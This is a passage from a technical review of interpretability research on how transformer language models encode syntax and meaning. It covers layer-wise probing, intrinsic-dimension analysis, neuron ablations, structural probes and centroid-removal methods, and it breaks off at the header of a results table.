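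The wider literature fits this reading. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers, of which 56 reported where probes worked best. The most common answer was the middle layers, but the studies typically described syntax as stronger there, not as absent elsewhere. Graichen et al. favour the view that the change from surface cues to deeper structure across layers is gradual and overlapping. They also found that researchers draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers differently, that 30% of all results concern BERT alone, and that 69% of the papers study only English.

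### Word identity and inflection in newer models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) extended layer-by-layer probing to 25 models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and to six languages. It separated a word's meaning from its grammar by probing for lexeme and inflection. *Walk* and *walked* share a lexeme, the dictionary word behind both forms, while *walked* and *jumped* share an inflection, the past tense.

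In English, a linear probe could identify inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy at nearly every layer. Accuracy was similar in the other languages, though somewhat lower in Turkish. Lexemes were easy to identify in the early layers but became harder to identify with depth. The decline was steepest in Turkish, from about 95% to 25%, and milder in large English decoders. These results fit poorly with a strict pipeline from syntax to meaning, because inflection, a grammatical property, stays easy to decode throughout the model, while the identity of the word, which is closely tied to its meaning, becomes harder to decode.

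Some of the difference may come from the tasks. There are thousands of lexemes but only a few inflections, and the probes made most of their errors on rare words. Selectivity for lexemes was also close to zero at every depth, which Li and Subramani take as a sign that the early accuracy reflects surface correlations. But recognizing the word is enough to solve the control task and is also most of what the lexeme task requires, so low selectivity doesn't show that word identity is missing from the early layers.

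### The high-dimensional phase in the middle layers

Probes need labels that someone has chosen. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) looked for stages of processing without using labels. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, they measured the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states at each layer, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe how nearby vectors differ. For example, points on a curled sheet of paper lie in three-dimensional space but have an intrinsic dimension of 2.

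The method estimates the dimension *d* from distances between neighbouring points. If points are spread evenly along a line, the distance needed to find twice as many neighbours is twice as long. On a flat surface it is about 1.41 times as long, and in ten dimensions only about 1.07 times. In general the factor is 2<sup>1/*d*</sup>, so *d* can be estimated by measuring how the distance grows.

Cheng and colleagues applied this to five decoders of roughly seven billion parameters, each with 32 layers and 4,096 units. They used the last token of 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of text. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, far below 4,096, but it rose to a clear peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. The peak came later in OPT, one of the five models, from about layer 17 to 23. Shuffling the words removed the peak, and in Pythia,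 another of the five, the peak grew during training, so it reflects something the models learned about ordered text.

They then ran some of the same probing tasks as Jawahar and colleagues. Accuracy on sentence length and individual words dropped as the dimension rose, though individual words later became easier to detect again, perhaps because the model was preparing to output one. Accuracy on swapped words, replaced words and reversed clauses generally reached or neared its maximum during the peak, then stayed fairly level. In OPT, both the peak and the plateau came later. Swapped words test syntax and the other two test meaning, so both became decodable in the same phase, with no clear gap between them.

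Models whose peak started earlier also tended to predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting layer and prediction error. But this comes from only five models on three collections of text. Nobody intervened on the dimension itself, so the peak may accompany linguistic processing without being necessary for it.

Whether a layer counts as high-dimensional also depends on the measure. Li and Subramani counted how many directions were needed to account for most of the variance in the hidden states. In Pythia 6.9B, which both studies tested, that number collapses in the middle layers, where Cheng and colleagues found a peak in dimensionality. Both results can be right, because the collapse coincided with a few units of very large magnitude. Such units can account for nearly all of the variance while nearby vectors still differ in many independent ways.

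### Why the best layer is weak evidence of location

The peak of a layer profile, a plot of probe accuracy by layer, is an unreliable guide to where a model keeps a property. A property that one layer adds to the residual stream can remain decodable in all later layers, and small differences in accuracy then determine which layer is the peak. Tense in BERT seems to fit this pattern, with probe accuracy of 89.5% at layer 5 and 90.0% at the peak, layer 9.

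The residual stream accumulates the outputs of earlier layers, so one remedy is to probe what a layer adds separately. Li and Subramani found that probes in the middle layers predicted lexemes with about 20% to 40% accuracy from attention outputs and 60% to 90% from the residual stream. Much of the lexeme information in the stream at those layers probably came from earlier layers or from the feed-forward blocks.

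How researchers combine the tokens can also move the peak. Jawahar and colleagues took most of their sentence vectors from a marker that BERT places at the start of the input. By layer 1, that marker has collected information from the words only once, which may explain why the probe could identify only 24.9% of the words at layer 1 but 65.0% at layer 2. When they built vectors from the first and last tokens of short phrases, the vectors grouped by type of phrase best at layer 1 and much less well in the upper half of the model. Their results therefore place information about phrases at layer 7 or layer 1, depending on the vectors and on what counts as information about phrases.

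A profile measured in one model also may not hold in another. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) found differences among BERT's close relatives, and OPT's late peak is an example among decoders. Code models differ even more. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found that probes could predict a program's syntax tree well from the early layers but worst from the middle ones, where the vectors mostly reflected what the program does. This is nearly the reverse of the usual result for English syntax, possibly because a program's syntax tree is closely tied to the notation of one programming language, which makes it more like surface form.

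Studies from 2026 agree that models encode syntax at more than one stage, but differ on how that encoding varies across layers. Acevedo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 encodes meaning most clearly in its central layers and syntax across a wider range, which they regard as only partial support for the pipeline. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) found in *Encoded but Not Decoded* that a syntactic relation remained decodable through the final layers of Qwen3 models.

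Lu and colleagues tested the relation between a verb and its unstated subject. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John should. They wrote 48 such items in English, Chinese and German, half of the *promise* type. When they asked the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen3 model to choose between the two names, it got 6 of the 24 *promise* items right, which suggests it was picking the nearest noun. A probe got about 90% right. Even the 14-billion-parameter model reached only 58% on a paraphrase version of these items, while a probe reached 100%.

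The probe scores are inflated because Lu and colleagues tested very few items and reported the best result across all layers and several combinations of tokens, but the gap is still large. They also compared the layer where the probe could read the answer with the layer where the model's own output matrix could. In instruction-tuned models, the output matrix could read it only about ten layers later, and preliminary experiments that swapped hidden states between inputs also suggested this delay. In these models, "the layer that carries this relation" could therefore mean either layer.

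## Whether individual neurons encode syntax or meaning

Finding the layer where a property is easiest to decode still leaves thousands of neurons and units that might carry it. Some researchers search them individually and report "syntax neurons" or "number units". A neuron deserves such a name only if it meets three conditions:

1. It responds to syntax and not to other things, such as an unusual noun.
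2. It does so across constructions, not just in one sentence template.
3. Without it, the model does worse on syntax, and not equally worse on everything else.

Most studies test only one or two of these.

### Number units in a recurrent network

The best-known early case is from before transformers became dominant. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied a recurrent network with 1,300 units in two layers. They gave it the beginnings of sentences such as "The boys near the car greet the guy" and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to *greet* or *greets*. They then set each unit to zero in turn and repeated the test.

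Two units stood out. When a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, removing unit 776 cut accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0%, about chance. When a plural noun came between a singular subject and its verb, removing unit 988 cut accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2%. Neither unit mattered when the verb came straight after the subject. For these easy sentences, the network spread information about number across more units, including ten that tracked the number of the most recent noun and so switched from plural to singular at *car*.

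Lakretz and colleagues also found that unit 1150 tracked sentence structure instead of grammatical number. Its value rose from the subject to the verb and dropped right after, even when a relative clause with its own verb came between them. Strong connections from this unit to the two number units, 776 and 988, kept them from overwriting the stored number too early. Unit 1150 comes close to a syntax neuron, but removing it alone had no effect comparable to removing 776 or 988. Accuracy on harder sentences fell when the researchers removed it together with other units that predicted the depth of the parse tree.

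The pattern is less clear in transformers. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found that some neurons in a multilingual version of BERT strongly favoured the correct verb form, but many more weakly favoured the wrong one.

### Units for 67 grammatical phenomena

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched seven transformers for units that respond to many kinds of syntax. They used functional localization, a method from neuroscience. Neuroscientists find the brain regions that process faces, for example, by comparing responses to faces with responses to other objects. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared responses to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 phenomena.

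For each phenomenon, they recorded the absolute value of every unit in the residual stream at the last token of each sentence. They then used a t-test to select the 1% of units whose absolute values differed most reliably between the two kinds of sentence. In Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers of 4,096 units, that is 1,310 units.

When they ran the search separately on two halves of the sentence pairs, the resulting sets shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. As a control, they randomly divided grammatical sentences into two groups and searched for units that distinguished the groups. The overlap was then 1.03%, about what two random samples of 1% of the units would share. The units found for each phenomenon therefore respond reliably to something in it.

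To test whether the models use these units, the researchers set the units to zero and checked on new sentence pairs whether each model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 when random units were set to zero. But the loss was 20.91 points in Gemma 3 4B, 12.72 in Mistral 7B and only 0.76 in DeepSeek 7B. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average would be 3.9 points. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) also found a modest effect, with a loss of about 3% from ablating syntactic neurons.

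The result also depends on how many units they removed and what they put in their place:

| Ablation | Loss from selected units | Loss from random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% of units, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% of units, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% of units, set to an average value | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

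Removing the selected units always does more damage than removing random ones, but sometimes the difference is only about two points. The losses were not largest for the phenomena with the most consistent units, so a unit's reliable response is a poor guide here to whether the model uses it, much as probe accuracy was in the amnesic experiments. Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured the damage only on grammar, so removing the units may harm other abilities just as much.

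### Agreement units and odd word choices

Kryvosheieva and colleagues then compared the sets of units for different phenomena. Three kinds of agreement stood out because they tended to share units. These were agreement between subject and verb, between determiner and noun (*this dog*, *these dogs*), and between a pronoun such as *himself* and the word it refers to.

They also tested whether these units respond to violations unrelated to syntax. For this control, BLiMP-Lex, they replaced a noun or verb in a grammatical sentence with another of similar length and frequency. For example, "The teacher opened the letter" could become "The carpet opened the letter". They checked by hand that the replacements affected only the meaning.

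| What the agreement units were compared with | Average overlap (%) |
|---|---|
| Units for the same kind of agreement | 23.10 to 68.91 |
| Units for other kinds of agreement | 15.26 to 23.17 |
| Units for odd word choices (BLiMP-Lex) | 13.33 |
| Units for syntax other than agreement | 5.72 to 8.23 |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax, because they overlap less with the units for odd words than with one another. But they overlap more with the units for odd words than with those for the rest of syntax. One plausible explanation is that some of the units respond to unexpected words, such as *carpet* in the example above and *is* in "The keys is". Such units would fail the first condition for a syntax neuron. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) points to a similar problem. Ablating features associated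 with ungrammatical sentences often changed the probability of grammatical sentences just as much.

No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 syntactic phenomena. The most general one, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks separately, units for subject–verb agreement were concentrated in the final layers and units for ellipsis in the first. They found few syntactic units in the middle layers, where probes for syntax usually do best.

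In Gemma, a multilingual model, the agreement units for Russian and English overlapped by 9.99% on average, and those for Chinese and English by 2.22%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject–verb agreement.

### Neurons that follow phrases and sentences

Ungrammatical test sentences can reveal units that detect errors, but a model also has to process correct sentences. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (An, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons whose activity repeats at the same rate as phrases or sentences. Each English test sentence has four words that form two two-word phrases, as in "fat rat sensed fear".

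They joined many such sentences together, recorded each neuron's value at every word, and treated the words as if four arrived per second. A neuron whose value repeats with every phrase then has a rhythm of two cycles per second (2 Hz), and one whose value repeats with every sentence has a rhythm of 1 Hz. A Fourier transform, which separates a signal into rhythms, measures the strength of each.

A neuron had to pass two tests to count as a phrase or sentence neuron. Its signal at 2 Hz or 1 Hz had to fall outside the range covering 95% of 1,000 random reorderings of its values. The signal also had to be stronger than in a control text with the words of each sentence shuffled, by a margin at least two standard deviations above the average margin.

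On the Chinese version of the test, such neurons made up up to 27% of a layer in Gemma, 22% in Gemma 2, 11% in Llama 2 and 4.5% in Llama 3.1. They were most common in the early layers of Gemma, the middle layers of GPT-2 and the later layers of the Llama models. Layers with many sentence neurons also tended to have many phrase neurons, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.99 across six models.

This evidence does not fully support the names "phrase neuron" and "sentence neuron". Nearly all the English sentences consist of a modifier, a noun, a verb and another noun. A neuron that responded to any noun would be active at every second word and produce a 2 Hz rhythm without tracking phrases. A neuron that responded to any verb would be active at every fourth word and produce both rhythms. Shuffling the words in the control text weakens these rhythms, so simple noun and verb detectors could pass the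 second test.

An and colleagues also found peaks in more natural sentences, but the sentences within each set were all the same length, either eight words or nine. A neuron that responded only to the last word of each eight-word sentence would produce all four peaks they observed for that length. They did not ablate the neurons, so the study provides no evidence on the third condition.

### Neurons that work with negative values

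In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) selected neurons without looking at grammar. A neuron's pre-activation is the number that enters the nonlinear function in the feed-forward block. Some older models used a function that turned every negative number into zero, so researchers got used to ignoring negative values. Many newer models use SiLU, which turns −1 into −0.27 and −5 into −0.03, so negative values can carry information.

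Kong and colleagues ranked neurons by how far their pre-activations departed from a bell curve. In the top 1% of each layer, they set only the negative pre-activations to zero. For comparison, they did the same to the neurons closest to a bell curve, adding more until the model predicted ordinary text equally badly. This required changing 20% to 50% of the neurons in each layer.

The grammar tests were BLiMP and TSE, and guessing scores 50% on both. TSE covers three kinds of dependency: subject–verb agreement, pronouns such as *himself*, and words such as *ever* that normally need a negative context. The last row for each model is the plain average of its scores on eight tests of science, reasoning, reading and truthfulness.

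| Model | Test | Intact | Top 1% altered | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 |
| | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| | Eight other tests | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 |
| | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| | Eight other tests | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| | Eight other tests | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |

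These results are strong evidence for the third condition in Llama and Mistral. Altering a few neurons lowered TSE accuracy to near chance and did limited damage elsewhere, while the control hurt TSE less and the other tests more. The contrast is much weaker in Qwen, where the two interventions did about the same damage to the other tests. BLiMP covers far more of grammar than TSE, and its scores fell only slightly in all three models, so these neurons seem to matter much more for some constructions than for others.

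Individual neurons in this group look more like detectors of word classes than of sentence structure. In Pythia 1.4B, one neuron gave *for* and *the* very different negative values although their input vectors were similar. Others singled out *and*, punctuation or numbers. Compared with the control, altering the top 1% in Llama especially hurt the prediction of determiners, punctuation and auxiliary verbs, but not of nouns or main verbs. A model that confuses such words would handle many dependencies poorly, even if none of these neurons represented a dependency.

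### Groups of neurons that back each other up

Removing neurons one at a time can miss a mechanism in which several neurons do the same job. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a clear example in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran about ten million prompts through the model, identified the neurons that most influenced each prediction, and grouped those that repeatedly appeared together.

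One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model follow *an* with a word that starts with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues measured the group's effect by KL divergence, which is 0 when the model's predictions stay the same and grows as they change. With almost all the other neurons in those layers switched off, the divergence was only 0.06. The group was necessary, but no single neuron in it was. The divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 when they removed any one of the six and rose to 4.56 when they removed all of them.

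The group is also specific, since 99.7% of the prompts on which it passed their tests ended in *an*. But it handles one spelling rule, not syntax in general. Groups of up to 128 neurons could account for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Shilov and colleagues warn that their method misses some groups, so the true share could be higher.

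Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a mechanism with a better claim to be syntactic. They traced most of Pythia 1B's subject–verb agreement to 18 neurons and one attention head. The model needs these components, and the same ones work for sentences with relative clauses, sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and natural examples from Wikipedia. However, they cover only one rule of grammar. The model learned agreement within the first 2% of its training, but the set of neurons responsible kept changing and became much smaller.

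### Neurons for meaning

There is much less evidence for neurons that encode meaning than for neurons that encode syntax. Grammar is easier to search for in this way because changing a single word ending can make a sentence ungrammatical, while changing its meaning usually requires different words. No study of meaning seems to cover as wide a range as the study of 67 grammatical phenomena.

The best causal evidence concerns the recall of facts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found small sets of neurons for the step from city to state, and changing these neurons' values changed the answer. This shows where the model retrieves a fact, which is narrower than showing where it encodes the meaning of a sentence.

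Shilov and colleagues also found groups of neurons that promote the vocabulary of a topic, such as football or abstract algebra. These made up 9.0% of the groups they classified but covered only 3.0% of the prompts that at least one classified group explained. Grammar groups made up 2.9% of the classified groups and covered 15.3% of those prompts. A language model labeled the groups, and Shilov and colleagues caution that some labels may be wrong or too broad.

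*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) studied semantic roles, which are closer to sentence meaning. It ablated neurons that seemed selective for the agent (who does something) or the location, and then fine-tuned the models to label such roles. The overall score changed by between -1.2 and +5.8 points. Scores were below 8% to begin with, and each figure comes from a single run, so these results don't show whether neurons for semantic roles exist.

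### Polysemantic neurons and the choice of coordinates

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) examined seven models and found that many neurons in the early layers respond to large collections of unrelated word sequences. A single neuron can also respond to both syntax and meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026), which sorts the texts that activate a neuron into clusters, describes a neuron with one cluster for causation and another for the use of prepositions.

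A unit can respond to several properties even when the model keeps those properties separate. Suppose a model stores number and tense in two units, adding (1, 1) for a plural subject and (1, −1) for the past tense. A plural subject in the past tense then gives (2, 0). Each unit responds to both number and tense, so each looks polysemantic. But the two properties still lie along separate directions, neither aligned with a single unit, because the sum of the units depends only on number and their difference depends only on tense.

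A model may also store more properties than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. No rotation of the axes can then give every property its own axis. Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can also be polysemantic without it, if the model stores properties along axes that do not line up with individual neurons. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a larger set of directions from the model's vectors, are the best-known response to superposition.

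The choice of coordinates therefore affects what researchers can find by ablation. In the earlier example, a plural subject raises each of 4,096 units by 0.05 standard deviations. A search through individual units would probably miss this, because with 500 sentences of each kind the expected t-statistic for any one unit is only about 0.8. Deleting 1% of the units would lower the accuracy of a probe on the whole vector by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but deleting the direction along which all the units shift would remove the information completely.

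A neuron can read such a direction because its pre-activation is a weighted sum of all the units in the residual stream. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes an attention head in Gemma 2B that writes the subject's grammatical number along one direction of the stream. A single neuron, number 2069 in layer 13, reads that direction. It promotes plural verb forms when its value is positive and singular forms when its value is negative.

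Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that would preserve Llama 3.1 8B's choice of verb in subject–verb agreement, and tested how much the result depends on the choice of coordinates. The set was about 100 times smaller when they counted neurons than when they counted the output units of the feed-forward blocks, although each output unit is only a weighted sum of neurons. When they ranked neurons with a better method, about 200 were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. They attribute the difference in size to the nonlinear function, which gives neurons a special role that output units lack.

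Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the units of the residual stream instead, and they acknowledge that other coordinates might reveal structure they missed. The high overlap between the units they found in each half of the data does not show that individual units encode syntax, because a fixed direction would have the same largest coordinates in both halves. This objection does less to weaken the link they found between different kinds of agreement. If two kinds of agreement shift the residual stream in similar directions, they will tend to share their most responsive units, even if no single unit means anything by itself.

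## Directions and subspaces for syntax and meaning

A property that no single unit carries may still lie along a direction, which usually mixes many units. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models generally store information in this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its popularity to a 2022 statement that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. The best-known illustration is older and comes from word vectors:

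vector(*king*) − vector(*queen*) ≈ vector(*man*) − vector(*woman*)

If this holds, adding one fixed "male to female" vector to *king* should give *queen*. How often it holds depends on the test. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early benchmark but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

### Versions of the linear representation hypothesis

Under the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents every feature it uses as a direction. This version is false. Some transformers, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak version applies to only some features, and Lee and colleagues point out that it is very hard to refute. A direction for sentiment supports the weak version but gives no reason to expect a direction for syntax.

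The result can also depend on how researchers define the feature. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. A search for a syntax direction may therefore fail only because the model represents grammar in different categories from those linguists use.

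"Direction" can mean either the change in a hidden state when a property changes, such as the average difference between sentences with plural and singular subjects, or the weights that a probe uses to read the property. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that these are different mathematical objects. Doubling the values of one unit and halving the weight that every later step gives it would leave the model's output unchanged. But the change from singular to plural along that unit would double, while a probe's weight on it would halve. So finding a probe's weights is not the same as finding the vector that would turn a singular subject into a plural one.

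Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that transformers have to use linear subspaces, because attention and the final output matrix read the residual stream through linear maps. In one experiment, they replaced the output matrix of a small transformer with a neural network and trained the model on modular division. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on its hidden states reached only about 20%, so the model had stored the answer in a nonlinear form once the output matrix no longer required a linear one. However, their theorem applies only to features that a linear map can already decode, so it can't establish that syntax is one of them.

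### A subspace for parse trees

A part of speech belongs to one word, so a direction for nouns is easy to imagine. A parse tree is harder to fit into this picture because it consists of relations between words. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, proposed that models might store the tree as distances. Their structural probe is a matrix *B* that defines a distance between the hidden states *h*<sub>i</sub> and *h*<sub>j</sub> of two words:

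*d*<sub>B</sub>(*h*<sub>i</sub>, *h*<sub>j</sub>)² = (*B*(*h*<sub>i</sub> − *h*<sub>j</sub>))<sup>T</sup>(*B*(*h*<sub>i</sub> − *h*<sub>j</sub>))

The method subtracts one hidden state from the other, multiplies the result by *B*, and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. Training adjusts *B* to bring this sum as close as possible to the number of links between the two words in the parse tree, for every pair of words in a sentence, across thousands of sentences.

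For example, suppose *B* sends *dogs* to (1, 0), *chase* to (0, 0) and *cats* to (0, 1). The squared distances are 1 from each noun to the verb and 2 between the nouns, as in the tree for "Dogs chase cats". The unsquared distance between the nouns is 1.41, not 2. Squared distances suit trees because each link can have its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and the squares then add up along any path. Hewitt and Manning also found that squared distances worked better in practice.

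They recovered a tree from the distances by connecting all the words of a sentence using the links with the smallest total distance. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", this should link *was* to *chef*, although *store* comes right before *was*. The table gives the percentage of correct links on newspaper text, and the rank correlation between the true and predicted distances.

| What the probe reads | Correct links (%) | Correlation of distances |
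|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each word linked to the next) | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT with 12 layers, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT with 24 layers, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

The lead of about 17 to 23 points over the untrained layer is good evidence that the models learned something about sentence structure. Hewitt and Manning also limited the number of rows in *B* and found no improvement beyond 64 or 128, although the hidden states had 768 or 1,024 units. The information therefore fits into a small part of the space, which *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls the syntactic subspace. This subspace still has far more dimensions than a single "syntax direction" would.

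Distances alone don't show the type of a link or which word depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to predict each word's depth in the tree, which gives the direction of each link but not its type. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends the method by using the angle between words as well as the distance. The angle can indicate the type of link, such as subject or object.

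### Whether the probe reads syntax or leans on meaning

Word meanings can reveal a sentence's structure. Someone who sees only the words *dog*, *bone* and *chewed* can guess which noun is the subject. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested whether probes rely on such cues. They trained probes on ordinary English sentences and tested them on sentences in which nonsense words replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" might become "The plims to the dreft are on the slorn", which has the same parse tree and keeps endings such as the plural *-s*.

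A probe that read only syntax should do equally well on real sentences and their nonsense versions, but every probe did worse on nonsense. The structural probe was scored by the correlation of distances and compared with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common links for a sentence of that length. On nonsense sentences, BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

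A related probe, trained to predict links rather than distances, lost an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models. With BERT, it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. So part of the usual score depends on familiar words, but the probe can still recover a good deal of structure without them.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say the fault may lie with the probes, which weren't trained on nonsense words, and don't conclude that the models lack syntax. Their handling of tokens may also have contributed, because they used only the first token when a model split a word into several. In a decoder such as GPT-2, that token's hidden state can't reflect the rest of the word, including an ending that marks it as a plural noun or a past-tense verb. Nonsense words probably split more often than real ones, which could explain part of GPT-2's poor result.

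Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found that the probability a model gave to a word had little effect on whether the probe placed it correctly. This need not conflict with the nonsense test, because a surprising word such as *furiously* in Chomsky's sentence is still a familiar adverb, while a nonsense word gives the model no such information.

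The distance between words had a much larger effect. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", the probe's accuracy in linking subject and verb fell by about 40 percentage points once they were three words apart. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link *are* to both *keys* and *cabinet*. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that most links in the training data join neighbouring words, so the probe may have learned to favour short links regardless of what the model encodes.

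If the structural probe captures the syntax that a model uses, models with higher probe scores should also handle grammar better. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models. The probe's score explained only about 5% of the variation in accuracy on BLiMP, the benchmark of minimal pairs, and the relationship was not statistically significant. For some of the hardest pairs, the paper also compared whether the probe found the crucial link, such as the one between subject and verb, with whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. The two results agreed only 40% to 60% of the time. There is therefore good evidence that a probe can decode syntax from a subspace, but much weaker evidence that models use that subspace to get grammar right.

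### Centroids for syntax and meaning

The structural probe compares words within a sentence and must be trained on a parsed corpus. Acevedo and colleagues instead averaged whole-sentence vectors, which let them study syntax and meaning with the same method. They mainly studied DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters.

The dataset began with 2,098 English sentences of 6 to 10 words, which a language model wrote to fit 96 part-of-speech templates. Each sentence was paired with a "syntax twin" that had the same template but an unrelated meaning, as well as with an English paraphrase and translations into six languages. After filtering, about 2,000 paraphrase pairs remained.

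The syntactic centroid *S* of a sentence is the average vector of all the twins that share its template. For "We must carefully observe the rules", the twins include "You could neatly arrange the items" and "She will kindly assist the newcomers". Their different meanings should largely cancel out, leaving what the sentences have in common. The semantic centroid *T* is the average vector of the six translations. It leaves out the original sentence and the paraphrase so that the later tests don't remove a sentence from itself. Going from four languages to six made no significant difference.

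To remove syntax from a sentence vector *X*, Acevedo and colleagues subtracted its projection along the centroid:

*X* ⊥ *S* = *X* − (*X* · *S* / |*S*|²) *S*

The dot product *X* · *S* measures how far *X* extends in the direction of *S*. Subtracting the component of *X* along *S* leaves a vector perpendicular to *S*. Meaning was removed in the same way, with *T* in place of *S*.

Subtracting the whole centroid would be simpler but can create a similarity that wasn't there. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0, but subtracting (0, 0, 5) from both gives (1, 0, −5) and (0, 1, −5), whose cosine similarity is 0.96. Projection avoids this because it removes only each vector's component along the centroid's direction.

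### Syntax at every depth, meaning in the middle

Acevedo and colleagues measured similarity by comparing neighbourhoods. Let *A* be the vectors of *N* original sentences and *B* the vectors of their twins or paraphrases, in the same order. For each sentence, one finds its nearest neighbour in *A* and looks up how that neighbour ranks in *B*, where rank 1 is the closest. One then repeats this from *B* to *A*:

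similarity = 1 − (average rank in *B* + average rank in *A*) / *N*

For 2,000 sentences in two unrelated spaces, both average ranks are about 1,000 and the similarity is 0. A score of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of about 300, so many neighbours can differ between the two spaces even when the score is high.

As a control, they removed the centroid of a randomly chosen template or sentence instead of the correct one, to test whether removing any centroid would do equal damage. They also paired sentences at random, which gave a similarity of about 0 at every layer.

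Similarity between syntax twins was high from the first layers to the last. Removing the right syntactic centroid lowered it substantially. Removing the wrong one lowered it less at every layer when vectors were averaged, but only in the early and late layers when they were concatenated. With concatenated vectors, removing the wrong centroid had an especially strong effect in the middle layers, and Acevedo and colleagues leave the reason open.

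Similarity between paraphrases started low, peaked in the central layers and fell clearly only at the last layer. Removing the matching semantic centroid eliminated much of this similarity, mainly in the central layers, while removing a mismatched centroid had a smaller effect. The smaller models Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B gave broadly similar results, although in Gemma the similarity between paraphrases peaked much earlier and then dipped deeply.

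They then removed each kind of information and measured the effect on the other. Removing the semantic centroid barely changed the similarity between syntax twins, and removing a wrong semantic centroid had a comparable effect. Removing the syntactic centroid considerably reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers, and by more than removing a wrong syntactic centroid did. Meaning therefore seemed easy to remove without harming syntax, but removing syntax did seem to harm meaning.

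Finally, they tested the altered vectors in two other ways. For syntax, they used a linear classifier to predict which of 96 templates a sentence followed. For meaning, they compared each sentence with all the paraphrases by cosine similarity and counted how often the correct paraphrase was among the three closest (paraphrase recall). Each number below comes from the best layer for that condition.

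| What they removed | DeepSeek-V3: template | DeepSeek-V3: paraphrase | Qwen2 7B: template | Qwen2 7B: paraphrase | Gemma 3 12B: template | Gemma 3 12B: paraphrase |
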